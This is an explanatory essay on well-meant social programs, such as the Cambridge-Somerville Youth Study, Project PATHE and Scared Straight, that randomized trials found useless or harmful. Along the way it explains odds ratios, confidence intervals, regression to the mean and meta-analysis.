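# Well-intentioned social programs that controlled trials found useless or harmful

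## What a harmful social program is and how a trial detects one

A social program is a service that a government, charity or school organizes to improve people's lives, such as counselling, extra schooling, housing aid or crime prevention. Since the 1930s, researchers have tested some of these programs in randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets the program. In several trials, a program that its staff trusted and its participants liked did no good, and in a few, the program seems to have left people worse off than they would have been without it.

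The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study is the oldest of the well-known cases. It was the first randomized controlled experiment in criminology, according to Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*, a page by the team that now directs the research. From 1939 to 1945, counsellors in two towns next to Boston visited boys at home, tutored them and took them on trips. Thirty years later, the criminologist Joan McCord set out to find the boys, by then in their forties. Her research assistant recalled in Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts* that many of them praised the counsellors unprompted, and that some thought they would otherwise have gone to prison. Ring (1995) reports in *Is Counselling Useful?* that about two thirds felt the project had helped them. That is presumably two thirds of the men who gave an opinion, since only 113 of those who had had counsellors returned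 McCord's questionnaire, according to her *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (1978).

McCord compared the court records of 253 men who had had a counsellor with those of 253 who had not, and found that 168 men in each group had been convicted as adults. She also found the counselled men worse off on some other measures, including illness and death.

The men knew whether they had enjoyed the counsellors' company, but none of them could observe how his own life would have gone without a counsellor. A man who stayed out of prison might well credit the counsellor who once took him to camp, even if a man from the next street who never had a counsellor stayed out of prison too. Ring concludes that testimonials are worthless as evidence that a treatment works. That seems right, though they are still decent evidence of whether people liked it.

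### What counts as harm

A program does harm when it leaves people worse off than they would have been without it. They can still end up better off than when they started, if they would have improved more without the program. People can also end up worse off than when they started even though a program helped them, if it only slowed their decline.

Suppose 400 pupils in a town apply for 200 places in an after-school club. Of the 200 who get places, 80 are truants in the year before the club opens, and 60 are truants a year later. The staff are pleased to see truancy fall by a quarter. But among the 200 who got no place, the number of truants falls from 80 to 40 over the same period, as children grow up and family crises pass. If the comparison is fair, the club hindered an improvement that would have happened anyway, and about 20 pupils are truants who would not have been without it, though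 nobody can tell which ones.

Conversely, outcomes can worsen during a program that works well. For example, the share of participating children who drink might rise from 5 percent at age 12 to 40 percent at age 16, but it would have reached 50 percent without the program.

The meaning of "without the program" varies by trial. The boys in the Cambridge-Somerville control group received no special services. In a trial of a new kind of court supervision, the control group would more likely get ordinary probation, so "harm" would mean that participants did worse than people on ordinary probation.

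A trial of the club could show a benefit, if there were clearly fewer truants among the pupils who won places than among those who did not, or harm, if there were clearly more. It could also end in a null result, which means that the evaluators cannot distinguish the club's effect from zero. A null result does not prove that the club does nothing, because the trial may have been too small to detect its effect.

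A program can also harm some people while helping others, and the average effect can hide this completely. Suppose that each group has 100 girls and 100 boys, and that without the club 30 of the girls and 30 of the boys would play truant. If the club reduces the number of truant girls to 15 and raises the number of truant boys to 45, both groups end the year with 60 truants and the average effect is zero. A program can also improve one outcome while worsening another. McCord (2003), in *Cures That Harm*, warns that some programs may reduce crime but increase mental illness and alcohol abuse.

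Two other terms are common in this literature. A boomerang effect is an increase in the behaviour that a program was supposed to reduce. A truancy club has a boomerang effect if it increases truancy, but if it reduces truancy and gets children drinking, it does a different kind of harm. "Iatrogenic", a term from medicine, describes harm that the treatment itself causes.

### Letting chance choose

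The comparison works only if the 200 pupils without places, called the control group, fare about as well as the other 200 would have without the club. If the head teacher gives the places to the keenest families, or to the most worrying children, the groups differ before the club starts, and no later comparison can cleanly separate the club's effect from that difference.

Randomization means choosing by chance. The head teacher puts 400 names in a hat and draws 200 for the club. Suppose 100 of the 400 pupils have a parent who drinks heavily, and nobody at the school knows this. About 50 of them will land in each group. The split will rarely be exact, but nineteen times in twenty the club group will get between 42 and 58 of them. The same holds for every other trait, including those nobody has thought of, which is the advantage of a lottery over even very careful matching. The Cambridge-Somerville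 staff used both methods. They sorted boys into similar pairs, then tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get a counsellor (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019, *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years*).

An evaluator can still lose the advantage of random assignment by counting only the pupils who took part. Suppose that 140 of the 200 pupils who won places came to the club and 60 never did. The absentees were mostly children already in a lot of trouble, and 32 of them played truant that year, compared with 28 of the 140 who came. If the evaluator counts only the pupils who came, their truancy rate is 20 percent, the same as the control group's, and she concludes that the club did no harm. But the control group still includes pupils who would not have come if they had won places, so she has compared the less troubled part of one group with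 the whole of the other.

Intention-to-treat analysis avoids the mistake by counting people in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they took part. The comparison is then 60 truants in 200 against 40 in 200, and the harm is visible again. However, this analysis measures the effect of offering the club rather than of attending it. When many people stay away, it understates the program's effect, good or bad, on those who attend.

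### Reading the size of an effect

Researchers often report yes-or-no outcomes as an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. The odds of truancy are 60 to 140, or 0.43, in the club group and 40 to 160, or 0.25, in the control group. Dividing the first by the second, before rounding, gives an odds ratio of 1.71. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. A ratio above 1 means the outcome is more common in the program group, which is bad if the outcome is truancy and good if it is finishing school.

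The share of truants is 50 percent larger, 30 percent instead of 20, so reading the odds ratio of 1.71 as "71 percent more truants" overstates the difference. The overstatement grows as the outcome becomes more common. Welsh and colleagues counted deaths up to the end of 2017 among 235 pairs of Cambridge-Somerville men, and found that 220 of the counselled men and 210 of the controls had died. They reported a relative risk, the ratio of the two shares, of 1.05. The same counts give an odds ratio of about 1.75, because the odds divide the number of dead by the number of survivors, and only 15 counselled men and 25 controls survived.

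A different random assignment would have given somewhat different figures. The confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. Evaluators usually compute a 95 percent interval, using a method that would produce an interval containing the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. For the club, the interval runs from 1.08, which is hardly any harm, to 2.72, which is nearly triple the odds of truancy.

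If the trial had only 100 pupils in the same proportions, with 15 truants among 50 club pupils and 10 among 50 controls, the odds ratio would still be 1.71, but the interval would run from 0.68 to 4.30. Because that interval includes 1, the result would be null. An evaluator could not conclude from it that the club was safe, since the interval also includes a fourfold increase in the odds of truancy. The interval that Welsh and colleagues gave for their relative risk of death, 0.99 to 1.11, also includes 1, but barely.

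Statistical significance concerns only how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if the program had no effect. Suppose that the club makes no difference, so that the 100 pupils who played truant (60 in the club group, 40 in the other) would have done so in either group. Drawing names from a hat then split those pupils by chance, just as it split the 100 children of heavy drinkers. Nineteen times in twenty, the club group would have received between 42 and 58 of them, but it received 60. A split at least as lopsided as 60 to 40 comes up about three times in a hundred. That is below five in a hundred, the threshold most researchers use by convention, so the result is significant at the 5 percent level.

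The three in a hundred is not the probability that the club is harmless, which also depends on how plausible the harm was before the trial. Significance is also a poor measure of importance, because even a trivial difference will be significant in a large enough trial.

### False alarms from many tests

The 5 percent convention works tolerably for a single question, but evaluators usually ask more than one. Suppose the club has no effect, and the researchers measure truancy and nineteen other outcomes, such as school marks, smoking, drinking, sleep and fights. Each outcome has a one-in-twenty chance of looking significant by luck, so the researchers will get one false alarm on average.

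If the outcomes are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Outcomes in the same children are usually correlated, which changes this probability but not the average of one false alarm. About half of the false alarms will look like harm and half like benefit. Analyzing boys and girls separately, or older and younger pupils, adds tests and therefore more false alarms.

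McCord advises measuring a broad range of outcomes, because a narrow evaluation may miss the part of people's lives that the program damaged. She is right, but measuring more outcomes also raises the chance of a false alarm. Evaluators can name their one or two main outcomes before the trial starts and treat a surprise among the others as a reason for another trial. They can also demand stronger evidence from each test. Dividing 5 percent by twenty gives a significance level of 0.25 percent per outcome, which keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5 percent. But a stricter level also makes real harm harder to detect. At 0.25 percent, the researchers would have dismissed the 20 extra truants in the first version of the story, where the harm was real.

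### Safety as well as efficacy

McCord thought evaluators had been asking only whether a social program worked, as if the worst it could do was waste money. Unless they also tested programs for "safety as well as efficacy", she wrote, the choice of programs "will remain a dangerous guess". She drew a comparison with medicines, citing a British trade group that publicly reprimanded the drug company Pfizer for promoting medicines for unapproved uses. No such reprimand could occur in the field of social intervention, she remarked. There was no public store of data that anyone could use to check whether a type of program met even minimum requirements. In her view, clients' gratitude could not show that a program was safe, because only a comparison with a control group can reveal harm.

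Unlike a pill, which has the same contents in every pharmacy, a counselling program changes with the counsellor and the town, so a good result in one place is a weaker guarantee for the next. This seems to be a reason for testing programs more often rather than exempting them from trials. Safety is also hard to establish. The trial with 100 pupils found no significant harm, but it was too small to show that the program was safe. An evaluator who takes McCord's demand seriously therefore has to report how much harm the confidence interval still allows.

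By 2003, when McCord published this argument, researchers had run trials of very different kinds of help. Scared Straight took teenagers into prisons, where inmates tried to frighten them away from crime. In psychological debriefing, counsellors had people retell a traumatic event in detail soon after it happened, to try to prevent lasting distress. D.A.R.E. (Drug Abuse Resistance Education) sent police officers into American classrooms to teach children to refuse drugs. Moving to Opportunity used a lottery to offer families in poor neighbourhoods help moving to better-off ones, and the results differed for boys and girls. The American income-maintenance experiments guaranteed poor families a minimum income, and researchers argued for years over whether the money was breaking up marriages. Boot camps put young offenders through military drill. Other group programs brought troubled teenagers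 together for counselling, where they may have encouraged one another to misbehave.

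## Why the people who run a program cannot see its harm

A hundred youths, all arrested in the past year, enter a program meant to keep them out of trouble. Over the next year the police arrest 50 of them again. Without the program, the police would have arrested 40.

The staff see arrests fall by half. They can name 50 young people who have gone a year without a new arrest, and they probably remember a conversation that seemed to change one of them. But ten more youths have a new arrest than would have had one without the program. The staff are honest and counted correctly, but they miss this harm because they can only compare this year with last year, and have no way to see what would have happened this year without the program.

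### No view of the untreated case

Even if the staff knew that 40 in 100 youths would have a new arrest without the program, a single caseworker would have trouble using that figure. In a caseload of 20, she should expect 8 youths to have a new arrest if the program has no effect and 10 if it does the harm described. But about one caseload in four would reach 10 or more by chance even if the program had no effect, so a count of 10 gives her little reason for alarm.

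Evaluators would also struggle to detect the harm. If 50 of 100 youths in the program and 40 of 100 controls were arrested again, the difference would not be statistically significant. Evaluators would need about 390 youths in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting harm of this size. The staff are trying to detect it with fewer youths and no control group.

### Improvement that would have come anyway

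Arrests would have fallen from 100 to 40 without any program, and this could happen even if no one reformed. People chosen at an extreme moment tend to be nearer their average later, whether or not anyone helps them. This tendency is called regression to the mean.

Suppose a town has 500 teenage boys, of whom 100 have a 60 percent chance of being arrested in any given year and 400 have a 10 percent chance. In the first year the police can expect to arrest 60 of the high-risk boys and 40 of the others, and a program enrols all 100 boys who were arrested. If the program has no effect, the police can expect to arrest 36 of the 60 and 4 of the 40 again the next year. The number of enrolled boys arrested would fall from 100 to 40, although each boy's chance of arrest had not changed.

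Of the 400 boys who had a clean first year, 60 are arrested in the second. This offsets the drop among the enrolled boys, so the police arrest 100 boys in the town each year. The program's staff do not work with those 60. If they had enrolled the 400 boys with clean records instead, they would have seen the number arrested rise from none to 60, and someone might well have closed the program.

Judges and teachers usually refer people to a program after something has gone wrong, such as an arrest or an expulsion. The staff of most programs for people in trouble can therefore expect to see some improvement even if they do nothing. That improvement can hide a lot of harm. Suppose 100 boys enter a program after being arrested, and 40 of them would be arrested again the next year without it. The program could cause another 59 to be arrested, and the staff would still see fewer boys arrested than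 the year before.

Unlike regression to the mean, growing up changes the youths themselves. Many teenagers who break the law stop as they get older, find work or lose touch with old friends. This would lower the town's total number of arrests, which regression to the mean leaves unchanged. The effect of age may be slight over a single year, but a counsellor who follows a boy from 15 to 20 may see a large change and cannot tell how much of it she caused.

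### Clients who leave and clients who come back

Staff also see some of their clients more than others. Say that 30 of the hundred youths quit the program early, and that 24 of those 30 are arrested again, as are 26 of the 70 who finish. The director can report that 37 percent of the youths who completed the program were arrested again, which is better than the 40 percent who would have been with no program. This is the same error as leaving the absentees out of the truancy club's results, but here nobody has to decide to leave anyone out. The youths who quit stop coming, so the staff's impressions come from those who stayed.

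Some harm appears only after contact ends. If a program lasts six months and the extra arrests it causes all come in the following six months, its staff will see none of them while it runs. According to *Deviancy training* (Gottfredson, 2010), the first evaluation of the Cambridge-Somerville study, published in 1951, found no overall difference between the counselled boys and the controls, and its tone made clear that the people who worked on the study expected benefits to emerge as the boys matured. The differences McCord found decades later favoured the controls, but by then a counsellor would have had no ordinary reason to hear how the boys had fared.

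The former clients whom staff meet again are not typical. A young man with a job and a baby may drop in to thank his old counsellor, but one in prison can't, and one who thinks the program made things worse is unlikely to bother. Most of the grateful visitors would have done well anyway, since 60 of the hundred youths would have had a clean year without help. Participants' own ratings have the same weakness, and so do the early claims of success for Scared Straight. Its supporters counted the teenagers who stayed out of trouble after a prison visit, but had no control group to compare them with.

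### Why more experience does not help

Psychologists disagree somewhat about why people make such mistakes. *Why Ineffective Psychotherapies Appear to Work* (Lilienfeld et al., 2014) describes 26 ways a therapy can appear effective when it is not, and traces the error to four biases. Naive realism is the assumption that the world is as it looks, so a therapist who sees a patient improve feels that she has seen the therapy work. Confirmation bias leads people to look for and remember whatever fits their beliefs. Illusory causation is seeing cause and effect between things that merely occur together, and the illusion of control is overestimating one's own influence over events.

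All four probably operate in social programs, whose staff chose the work because they believe in it. But a caseworker free of all four would still see arrests fall from 100 to 50.

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) puts more weight on the information people receive. It distinguishes the setting in which someone learns from the setting in which he applies the lesson. A learning environment is kind when the two match and feedback is accurate and plentiful, and wicked when they do not match and feedback is poor, misleading or missing. One example is a personnel manager who hires only applicants with high scores on a test, and so never finds out how the low scorers would have performed. If he also gives the people he hires excellent mentors, their good work will seem to prove the value of the test.

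Program staff are in much the same position as this manager. They learn from clients who have all had the program, disproportionately those who stayed and did well, and use them to infer how such people would do without it. Hogarth and colleagues note that a larger sample might not help when the mismatch is systematic. A counsellor with twenty years' experience has seen many more clients than a beginner, but no more of the untreated cases she would need to judge the program. Being humbler would not give her those cases, and a more sceptical replacement would lack them too.

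The standard example of a wicked environment is a physician at a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else could. He felt his patients' tongues and predicted which of them would develop the disease. He was always right, because he carried the infection from one mouth to the next on his hands. Something similar could happen in a harmful program. A caseworker might give extra sessions to the boys he thinks most likely to offend. If the sessions make offending more likely, his predictions will come true, and he will conclude that he is good at spotting future offenders, and perhaps that the boys needed even more sessions.

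### Project PATHE

One American program allows a direct comparison between the opinions of people on the spot and the result of a trial. Project PATHE (Positive Action Through Holistic Education) ran in seven schools in Charleston, South Carolina, between 1980 and 1983. Its staff tried to improve each school as a whole and also picked out pupils at high risk of academic or behavioural problems. In each school, two full-time specialists, usually a teacher and a counsellor, gave these pupils individual plans, tutoring and counselling. In the most intensive year, these pupils averaged 18 contacts with a specialist, about two a month. Three quarters of them received help for one school year and the rest for two.

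In surveys during PATHE's last year, 62 to 94 percent of teachers, depending on the school, agreed that the program had a positive effect on discipline problems, and 80 to 100 percent agreed that it had a positive effect on academic achievement.

Gottfredson, a criminologist, tested the individual help by randomly assigning 1,161 referred pupils, within each school, to receive it or not. The two groups looked equivalent at the start on measures including test scores, suspensions and disciplinary referrals.

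The trial's results on schoolwork mostly supported the teachers' view. Among pupils in the twelfth and final grade, 76 percent of those with a specialist graduated, against 42 percent of those without. In the program's first year, 77 percent of the helped pupils moved up a grade, compared with 70 percent of the controls. But in six of the seven schools, the pupils who had received help scored higher on measures of problem behaviour. Across all the schools together, the groups differed significantly on only one of seven such measures, involvement with drugs, with the controls reporting less.

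The evidence of harm is fairly weak. If the help had no effect on behaviour, each school's result would be like a coin toss, and six or more of the seven would go against the program about 6 percent of the time. Seven independent measures would also give about a 30 percent chance of at least one false positive. The difference in drug use was large and significant in only one school, where the specialists had the fewest contacts with pupils, about eight per pupil. Gottfredson herself found it hard to imagine how occasional tutoring and counselling could increase drug use.

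The result at that school is still hard to dismiss. Thirty percent of the helped pupils withdrew from school, compared with 17 percent of the controls, and the drug survey reached only pupils who had stayed. If the pupils who left were the more troubled ones, their absence should have made the program look better, but the helped pupils still reported more drug use than the controls. In exit interviews, the school's specialists could not recite the principles that were supposed to guide their work. They seem to have relied more than specialists elsewhere on their own theories of how to help young people.

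The teachers may have been right about their schools. The survey asked about PATHE, which included schoolwide changes as well as the specialists. After the first year, pupils in the participating high schools reported less delinquency and drug use and had fewer suspensions, while pupils in a comparison high school showed no significant change. Schools were not assigned to the program at random, so this evidence is weaker than the trial's, but it is consistent with calmer corridors. The National Gang Center, an American body that lists prevention programs, rates PATHE as effective and describes it as a program to change the whole school.

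So a teacher could have been right that discipline had improved without knowing whether the specialists' pupils were doing better or worse than equally troubled pupils at her school who had lost the draw. To notice a difference, she would have had to know who was in which group and keep count for a year.

### When a practitioner's judgement deserves trust

Professionals' hunches can still be valuable. Researchers in the early 1990s studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they knew, but the researchers identified a range of cues by questioning them closely about particular cases. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses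 at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training program. A hospital that ignored such hunches until a trial had tested them would have wasted knowledge that its doctors lacked.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) use the nurses as an example of real skill. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts such as fire commanders, who often think of a single plan, imagine carrying it out, and act on it if it seems likely to work. Kahneman, who had studied errors of judgement, expected to disagree with him about when to trust an expert's intuition, as Klein did, but they mostly agreed.

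They set two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relation to what happens next. The expert must also have had an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise describe a consensus that expertise emerges only under conditions researchers can specify.

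An expert's confidence does not show that a judgment is accurate. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he could predict how each would turn out. The feeling persisted even after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

Staff in social programs meet both conditions for part of their work. A good youth worker can probably tell when a boy is hiding something or an argument is about to become a fight, and he finds out within minutes whether he was right. Staff can also notice harm that is quick and unusual, such as a child who leaves every session in tears. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm among professionals. In Kahneman's view, a psychotherapist may know a patient very well and get ample feedback on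 her short-term judgements, while the feedback on failures of long-term judgement is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Success with short-term judgements can make her too confident in her long-term ones.

Predicting whether a boy will later offend meets the conditions poorly, because the cues are weak and the youth worker learns the outcome late, if at all. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between experts' judgements and predictions by formula, most of them in psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in about half of the comparisons and the experts in only eight, with no difference in the rest. The formulas had a large advantage on some subjects, including juvenile delinquency.

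Judging whether the program has made a boy more likely to offend is harder still, because the youth worker never gets feedback on that question. The nurse who suspected an infection could check her judgment against a blood test. But her skill was in recognizing sick infants, and she could not have used it to tell whether a drug given to all of them was saving some or killing some. She would have needed to compare them with infants who did not get the drug. A youth worker can likewise spend decades getting better at reading the boys he works with without learning whether the program makes them more likely to offend.

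His knowledge is still useful to an evaluator, particularly before a trial begins. Kahneman and Klein recommend an exercise called a premortem, in which a team imagines its plan has ended in disaster and takes two minutes to write down why. Staff who know the youths may think of dangers that would not occur to a researcher, such as a lift home that puts two rival groups in the same van. The evaluator can then measure whether those things happen.

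## Adding a control group: Scared Straight

In September 1976, inmates at Rahway State Prison in New Jersey began trying to frighten teenagers away from crime. They belonged to the Lifers' Group, about 40 men serving sentences of more than 25 years. Police departments, schools and youth agencies brought groups of young people to the prison. The visitors toured a cell block and an isolation cell, then sat in the auditorium while the inmates told them about life inside. The talk was aggressive and often included exaggerated stories of rape and murder. The visit lasted two or three hours.

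The inmates described their aim more gently. Finckenauer and Storti's *Juvenile Awareness Project Help* reprints a statement in which the group said it was showing young people that prisons hold sad men rather than bad ones. The inmates thought a teenager might take advice from them that he would not take from a parent. They also adjusted their talk to the visitors, whom they sorted into the "good", who had never been in trouble, the "bad", who had committed minor offences, and the "ugly", who had already been locked up or come close to it.

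### The theory of deterrence

The case for the visits rests on deterrence theory, which holds that people commit fewer crimes when they expect to be punished for them. The effect depends on how likely, how swift and how severe they expect the punishment to be. James Finckenauer, a criminologist at Rutgers University who evaluated the Rahway program, thought the inmates could affect only the expected severity. A boy who has already broken the law knows from experience how often the police catch him and how lightly the juvenile court is likely to treat him, and a lecture from a prisoner won't change either.

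In *Juvenile Awareness Project*, Finckenauer (1979) also cited surveys in which teenagers' beliefs about the certainty of punishment had some deterrent effect, while their beliefs about its severity had little. If that is right, the inmates were trying to change beliefs about severity, which matter less. The inmates were also most likely to surprise the youths who knew least about police and courts, many of whom would have stayed out of trouble anyway.

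### Success rates without a comparison

The inmates wrote to their visitors' parents to ask how the young people were doing, and the answers were very encouraging. In March 1977, a newspaper reported that police had arrested only nine of 600 young ex-offenders since their visits. By August 1978, the published claim was that some 8,000 young people had taken part and that their rate of reoffending had fallen from 86.2 percent to 10.2 percent. Finckenauer and Storti distrusted these figures because parents chose whether to reply, did not always know what their children were doing, and might disagree about what counted as reoffending.

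Arnold Shapiro's 1978 documentary *Scared Straight!* made the program famous, and television stations across the United States had shown it by the following spring. According to the film, 16 of its 17 delinquents had stayed within the law for three months after their visit, a success rate of 94 percent. Other success rates in the film ranged from 80 to 90 percent. Miller and Hoelter disputed these rates in *Testimony before the U.S. House of Representatives Subcommittee on Human Resources* and criticized how the filmmakers had chosen the youths. But the film was popular, and more than 30 jurisdictions soon had similar programs.

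Neither the inmates nor the filmmakers could say how many of the youths would have stayed out of trouble if they had never gone to Rahway.

### Finckenauer's evaluation

Finckenauer set out to add the missing control group. He randomly picked 21 of the 49 New Jersey agencies that had brought groups to the prison in the autumn of 1977, and asked each for a list of young people it meant to send next. He planned to choose at random which of them would go. He hoped for 50 visitors and 50 controls, but only nine agencies took part, and he got 46 visitors and 35 controls. He expected the visits to make no difference.

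After at least six months, he checked the juvenile court records. Nineteen of the 46 visitors (41 percent) had a new offence on record, compared with four of the 35 controls (11 percent). The odds ratio is 5.45, with a confidence interval from 1.65 to 18.02.

Of the 35 young people in the control group, who did not visit the prison, 31 (89 percent) stayed out of the court records for at least six months. The film's success rate was 94 percent, or 16 of 17 youths. If each of those 17 had an 89 percent chance of staying out of the records without a visit, 16 or more of them would do so about four times in ten. The youths in the film may have had worse records than Finckenauer's controls, which would make 94 percent more impressive, but the film doesn't give enough information to tell.

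Finckenauer's result also has a serious weakness. He reported that assignment was "not purely random for all agencies", and 59 percent of the visitors already had a record of delinquency, compared with 40 percent of the controls. He considered the groups well matched because the difference was not statistically significant. That is too generous, since a difference of 19 percentage points can easily miss significance in a sample of 81 and still distort the result. If some agencies sent the boys who worried them most, the visitors would have offended more than the controls regardless of what the inmates told them.

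But the difference in records explains only a little of the gap. Among youths with a record, 13 of 27 visitors and 3 of 14 controls offended again. Among those without one, the figures were 6 of 19 and 1 of 21. If the visitors had offended at the same rates as controls with the same kind of record, about 7 of the 46 would have had a new offence, rather than 19. This calculation can't correct for differences missing from the court records, such as a caseworker's sense that a boy was heading for trouble.

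A better check uses only the agencies that followed the lottery. In *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013) report that 31 percent of the visitors in those agencies offended again, compared with 17 percent of the controls. The gap is less than half as large but in the same direction. They say in one place that three of eleven agencies broke the rules and in another that six of eleven did, while Finckenauer's own report counts only nine agencies in all. The Rahway trial is therefore decent evidence against an 80 to 90 percent success rate, but it doesn't reliably show that the visits nearly quadrupled offending.

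Finckenauer and Storti had also tested the same 81 young people on nine measures of attitude, and the groups differed significantly on only one, attitudes to crime. The visitors' opinion of crime had fallen, as the inmates would have wanted, while the controls' had risen. (Petrosino and colleagues describe the visitors as doing much worse on this measure, which seems to be a misreading.) With nine measures, a single significant difference could easily be due to chance. If the change was real, the visitors got into more trouble with the courts than the controls did even though their opinion of crime had fallen.

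### Combining the trials

Petrosino and colleagues conducted a systematic review, searching for every relevant trial by rules they had stated in advance. They published it through both the Campbell Collaboration and its medical counterpart, Cochrane. To qualify, a study had to assign young people to a prison visit or no program, either at random or by a near equivalent such as alternating cases. It also had to measure later offending.

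Their searches turned up about 500 references, of which 30 were evaluations and 11 looked like randomized trials. They rejected one trial because it did not measure offending and another because its assignment turned out not to be random. The remaining nine came from eight American states and dated from 1967 to 1992. The reviewers reported 946 participants, but that total seems to omit the Texas trial, because the sample sizes they list for the other eight add up to exactly that number.

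Two of the nine, in Kansas and Mississippi, did not report what share of each group offended again. The other seven did.

| Program | Young people | Visitors who offended | Controls who offended | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan reformatory tours, 1967 | 60 | 43% | 17% | 3.75 (1.11–12.67) |
| Menard prison, Illinois, 1979 | 161 | 17% | 12% | 1.51 (0.61–3.77) |
| JOLT, Michigan, 1979 | 227 | not given | not given | 1.05 (0.54–2.07) |
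| Insiders, Virginia, 1981 | 80 | 41% | 39% | 1.09 (0.44–2.66) |
| Face-to-Face, Texas, 1981 | 79 | 36% | 28% | 1.48 (0.57–3.83) |
| Rahway, New Jersey, 1982 | 81 | 41% | 11% | 5.45 (1.65–18.02) |
| SQUIRES, California, 1983 | 108 | 81% | 67% | 2.09 (0.86–5.09) |

The meaning of "offended" differs slightly in each row, ranging from contact with the police in Illinois to arrest in California. The programs varied too. Inmates shouted and made threats at Rahway and in Virginia, boys in Texas lived as prisoners for 13 hours, and the 1967 program seems to have consisted of only two tours of a reformatory.

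Only two of the seven intervals exclude 1, so five of the trials have null results when read individually. But all seven trials were small, and even the largest, with 227 young people, could easily have missed a moderate harm. They are more informative together, because all seven lean towards harm. If the visits made no difference, each trial would be about equally likely to lean either way, and all seven would lean towards harm only about once in 128 times.

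A meta-analysis combines the trials into one estimate, giving more weight to those that measured the effect more precisely. JOLT gets about a quarter of the weight and Rahway about a twelfth. The text of the Campbell review and the Cochrane version (2013) both give a pooled odds ratio of 1.68, with an interval from 1.20 to 2.36, although a chart in the Campbell review gives 1.64 (1.16 to 2.32). These estimates assume that every program had the same true effect. A random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between programs, gives 1.72, with a wider interval from 1.13 to 2.62.

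### What an odds ratio of 1.68 means

Suppose 40 of every 100 youths would reoffend without a visit. The odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.68 gives odds of 1.12, or about 53 youths in 100. The visit would therefore have led 13 more of them to reoffend, an increase of about a third. At the ends of the confidence interval, 44 or 61 would reoffend.

The same odds ratio means a smaller absolute harm for youths who are less likely to offend. If 10 in 100 would offend without the visit, about 16 would offend with it. But a school that sends whole classes on prison tours could still cause a lot of offending, because it sends many more children.

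### Removing the weak trials

Rahway has the worst problems with assignment and the largest harm, so the reviewers recalculated the result without it. The odds ratio fell to 1.47 (interval 1.03 to 2.11). The reviewers also worried about JOLT, whose evaluators had dropped an unknown number of young people who never turned up. Leaving out only JOLT raised the odds ratio to 1.96 (1.25 to 3.08), and leaving out both studies gave 1.68 (1.10 to 2.58). The harm remained statistically significant in all three calculations.

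A harsher test is to remove the only two trials that were individually significant, Rahway and the 1967 tours. Weighting the other five by their precision gives an odds ratio of about 1.35, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.96, which is not statistically significant. This isn't a fair best estimate, because it discards trials for having found harm. The 1967 trial was also one of the better ones, since its researchers used a table of random numbers and the people who collected the court data did not know who had been on the tours. But the test does show that the statistical significance of the harm depends on two trials with a total of 141 young people.

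That interval also leaves little room for a benefit. Even at its favourable end, 38 youths in 100 would offend after a visit, compared with 40 without one. There is moderately good evidence that these programs do harm and almost none that they reduce crime, so someone can decide against sending a child to one without being sure of the harm.

### Other reasons for caution

The pooled figure covers only the first follow-up in each trial, usually at about six months. In Virginia, the visitors did better than the controls at nine and twelve months, but the evaluators had lost 42 percent of the sample by nine months and 55 percent by twelve. In Texas, the controls did better according to court records, while the visitors did better according to the boys' own reports of their offending. The reviewers trusted the court records more, which seems reasonable, though such records miss most teenage offending.

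For most of the trials, the evaluators also did not explain how they hid each assignment from staff until the youth had entered the study. If staff knew that the next youth to enter would go on a prison visit, they might have picked a particular boy for it, which would bias the result in the same way as at Rahway.

Nobody knows how the visits would cause crime, which is another reason for doubt. Evaluators of an Oklahoma program argued that blaming a two-hour visit when a teenager gets into trouble is as simplistic as expecting the visit to keep him out of it. Finckenauer suggested a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which the visit encourages a boy to become the delinquent that adults take him for. Troubled teenagers may also influence one another on such trips. Petrosino and colleagues first suspected that the most brutal presentations backfired, but the 1967 tours apparently involved no presentation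 and had one of the worst results.

The theory that the visits prevent crime is also weak, so it would be odd to dismiss the trials for lack of a mechanism. If threats of punishment deter young people, prosecution should deter them at least as well. Petrosino and other colleagues reviewed 29 randomized trials comparing formal processing in the juvenile courts with releasing young offenders or diverting them to services. Prosecution did not reduce later offending, and in some trials it increased it.

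The opinions of the people involved did not indicate whether the visits worked. In Illinois, the participants, parents and teachers who answered the evaluators' surveys unanimously supported the visits, and the inmates were enthusiastic too. In California, the visitors did better than the controls on all eight measures of attitude, including attitudes to police and school, but were more likely to be arrested within a year.

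### "Our program is different"

Shapiro complained in 2011 that the newest of these studies was almost twenty years old and that the programs had changed a great deal since. Petrosino and colleagues replied that results had not improved across the seven pooled trials, which date from 1967 to 1983. This is a weak answer, because a trend that ends in 1983 is little evidence about a program in 2011. A visit in which inmates talk with teenagers instead of screaming at them could plausibly do less harm.

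A stronger reply is that some of the old programs were already of the gentler kind. In Mississippi's Project Aware, inmates ran a five-hour educational session without confrontation, and the visitors then averaged 1.32 offences in a year, against 1.25 for the controls. A Kansas program matched each youth with an inmate of similar personality, and its trial found no difference in offending either. Neither trial is strong evidence of harm, but they give no reason to expect a gentler approach to prevent crime.

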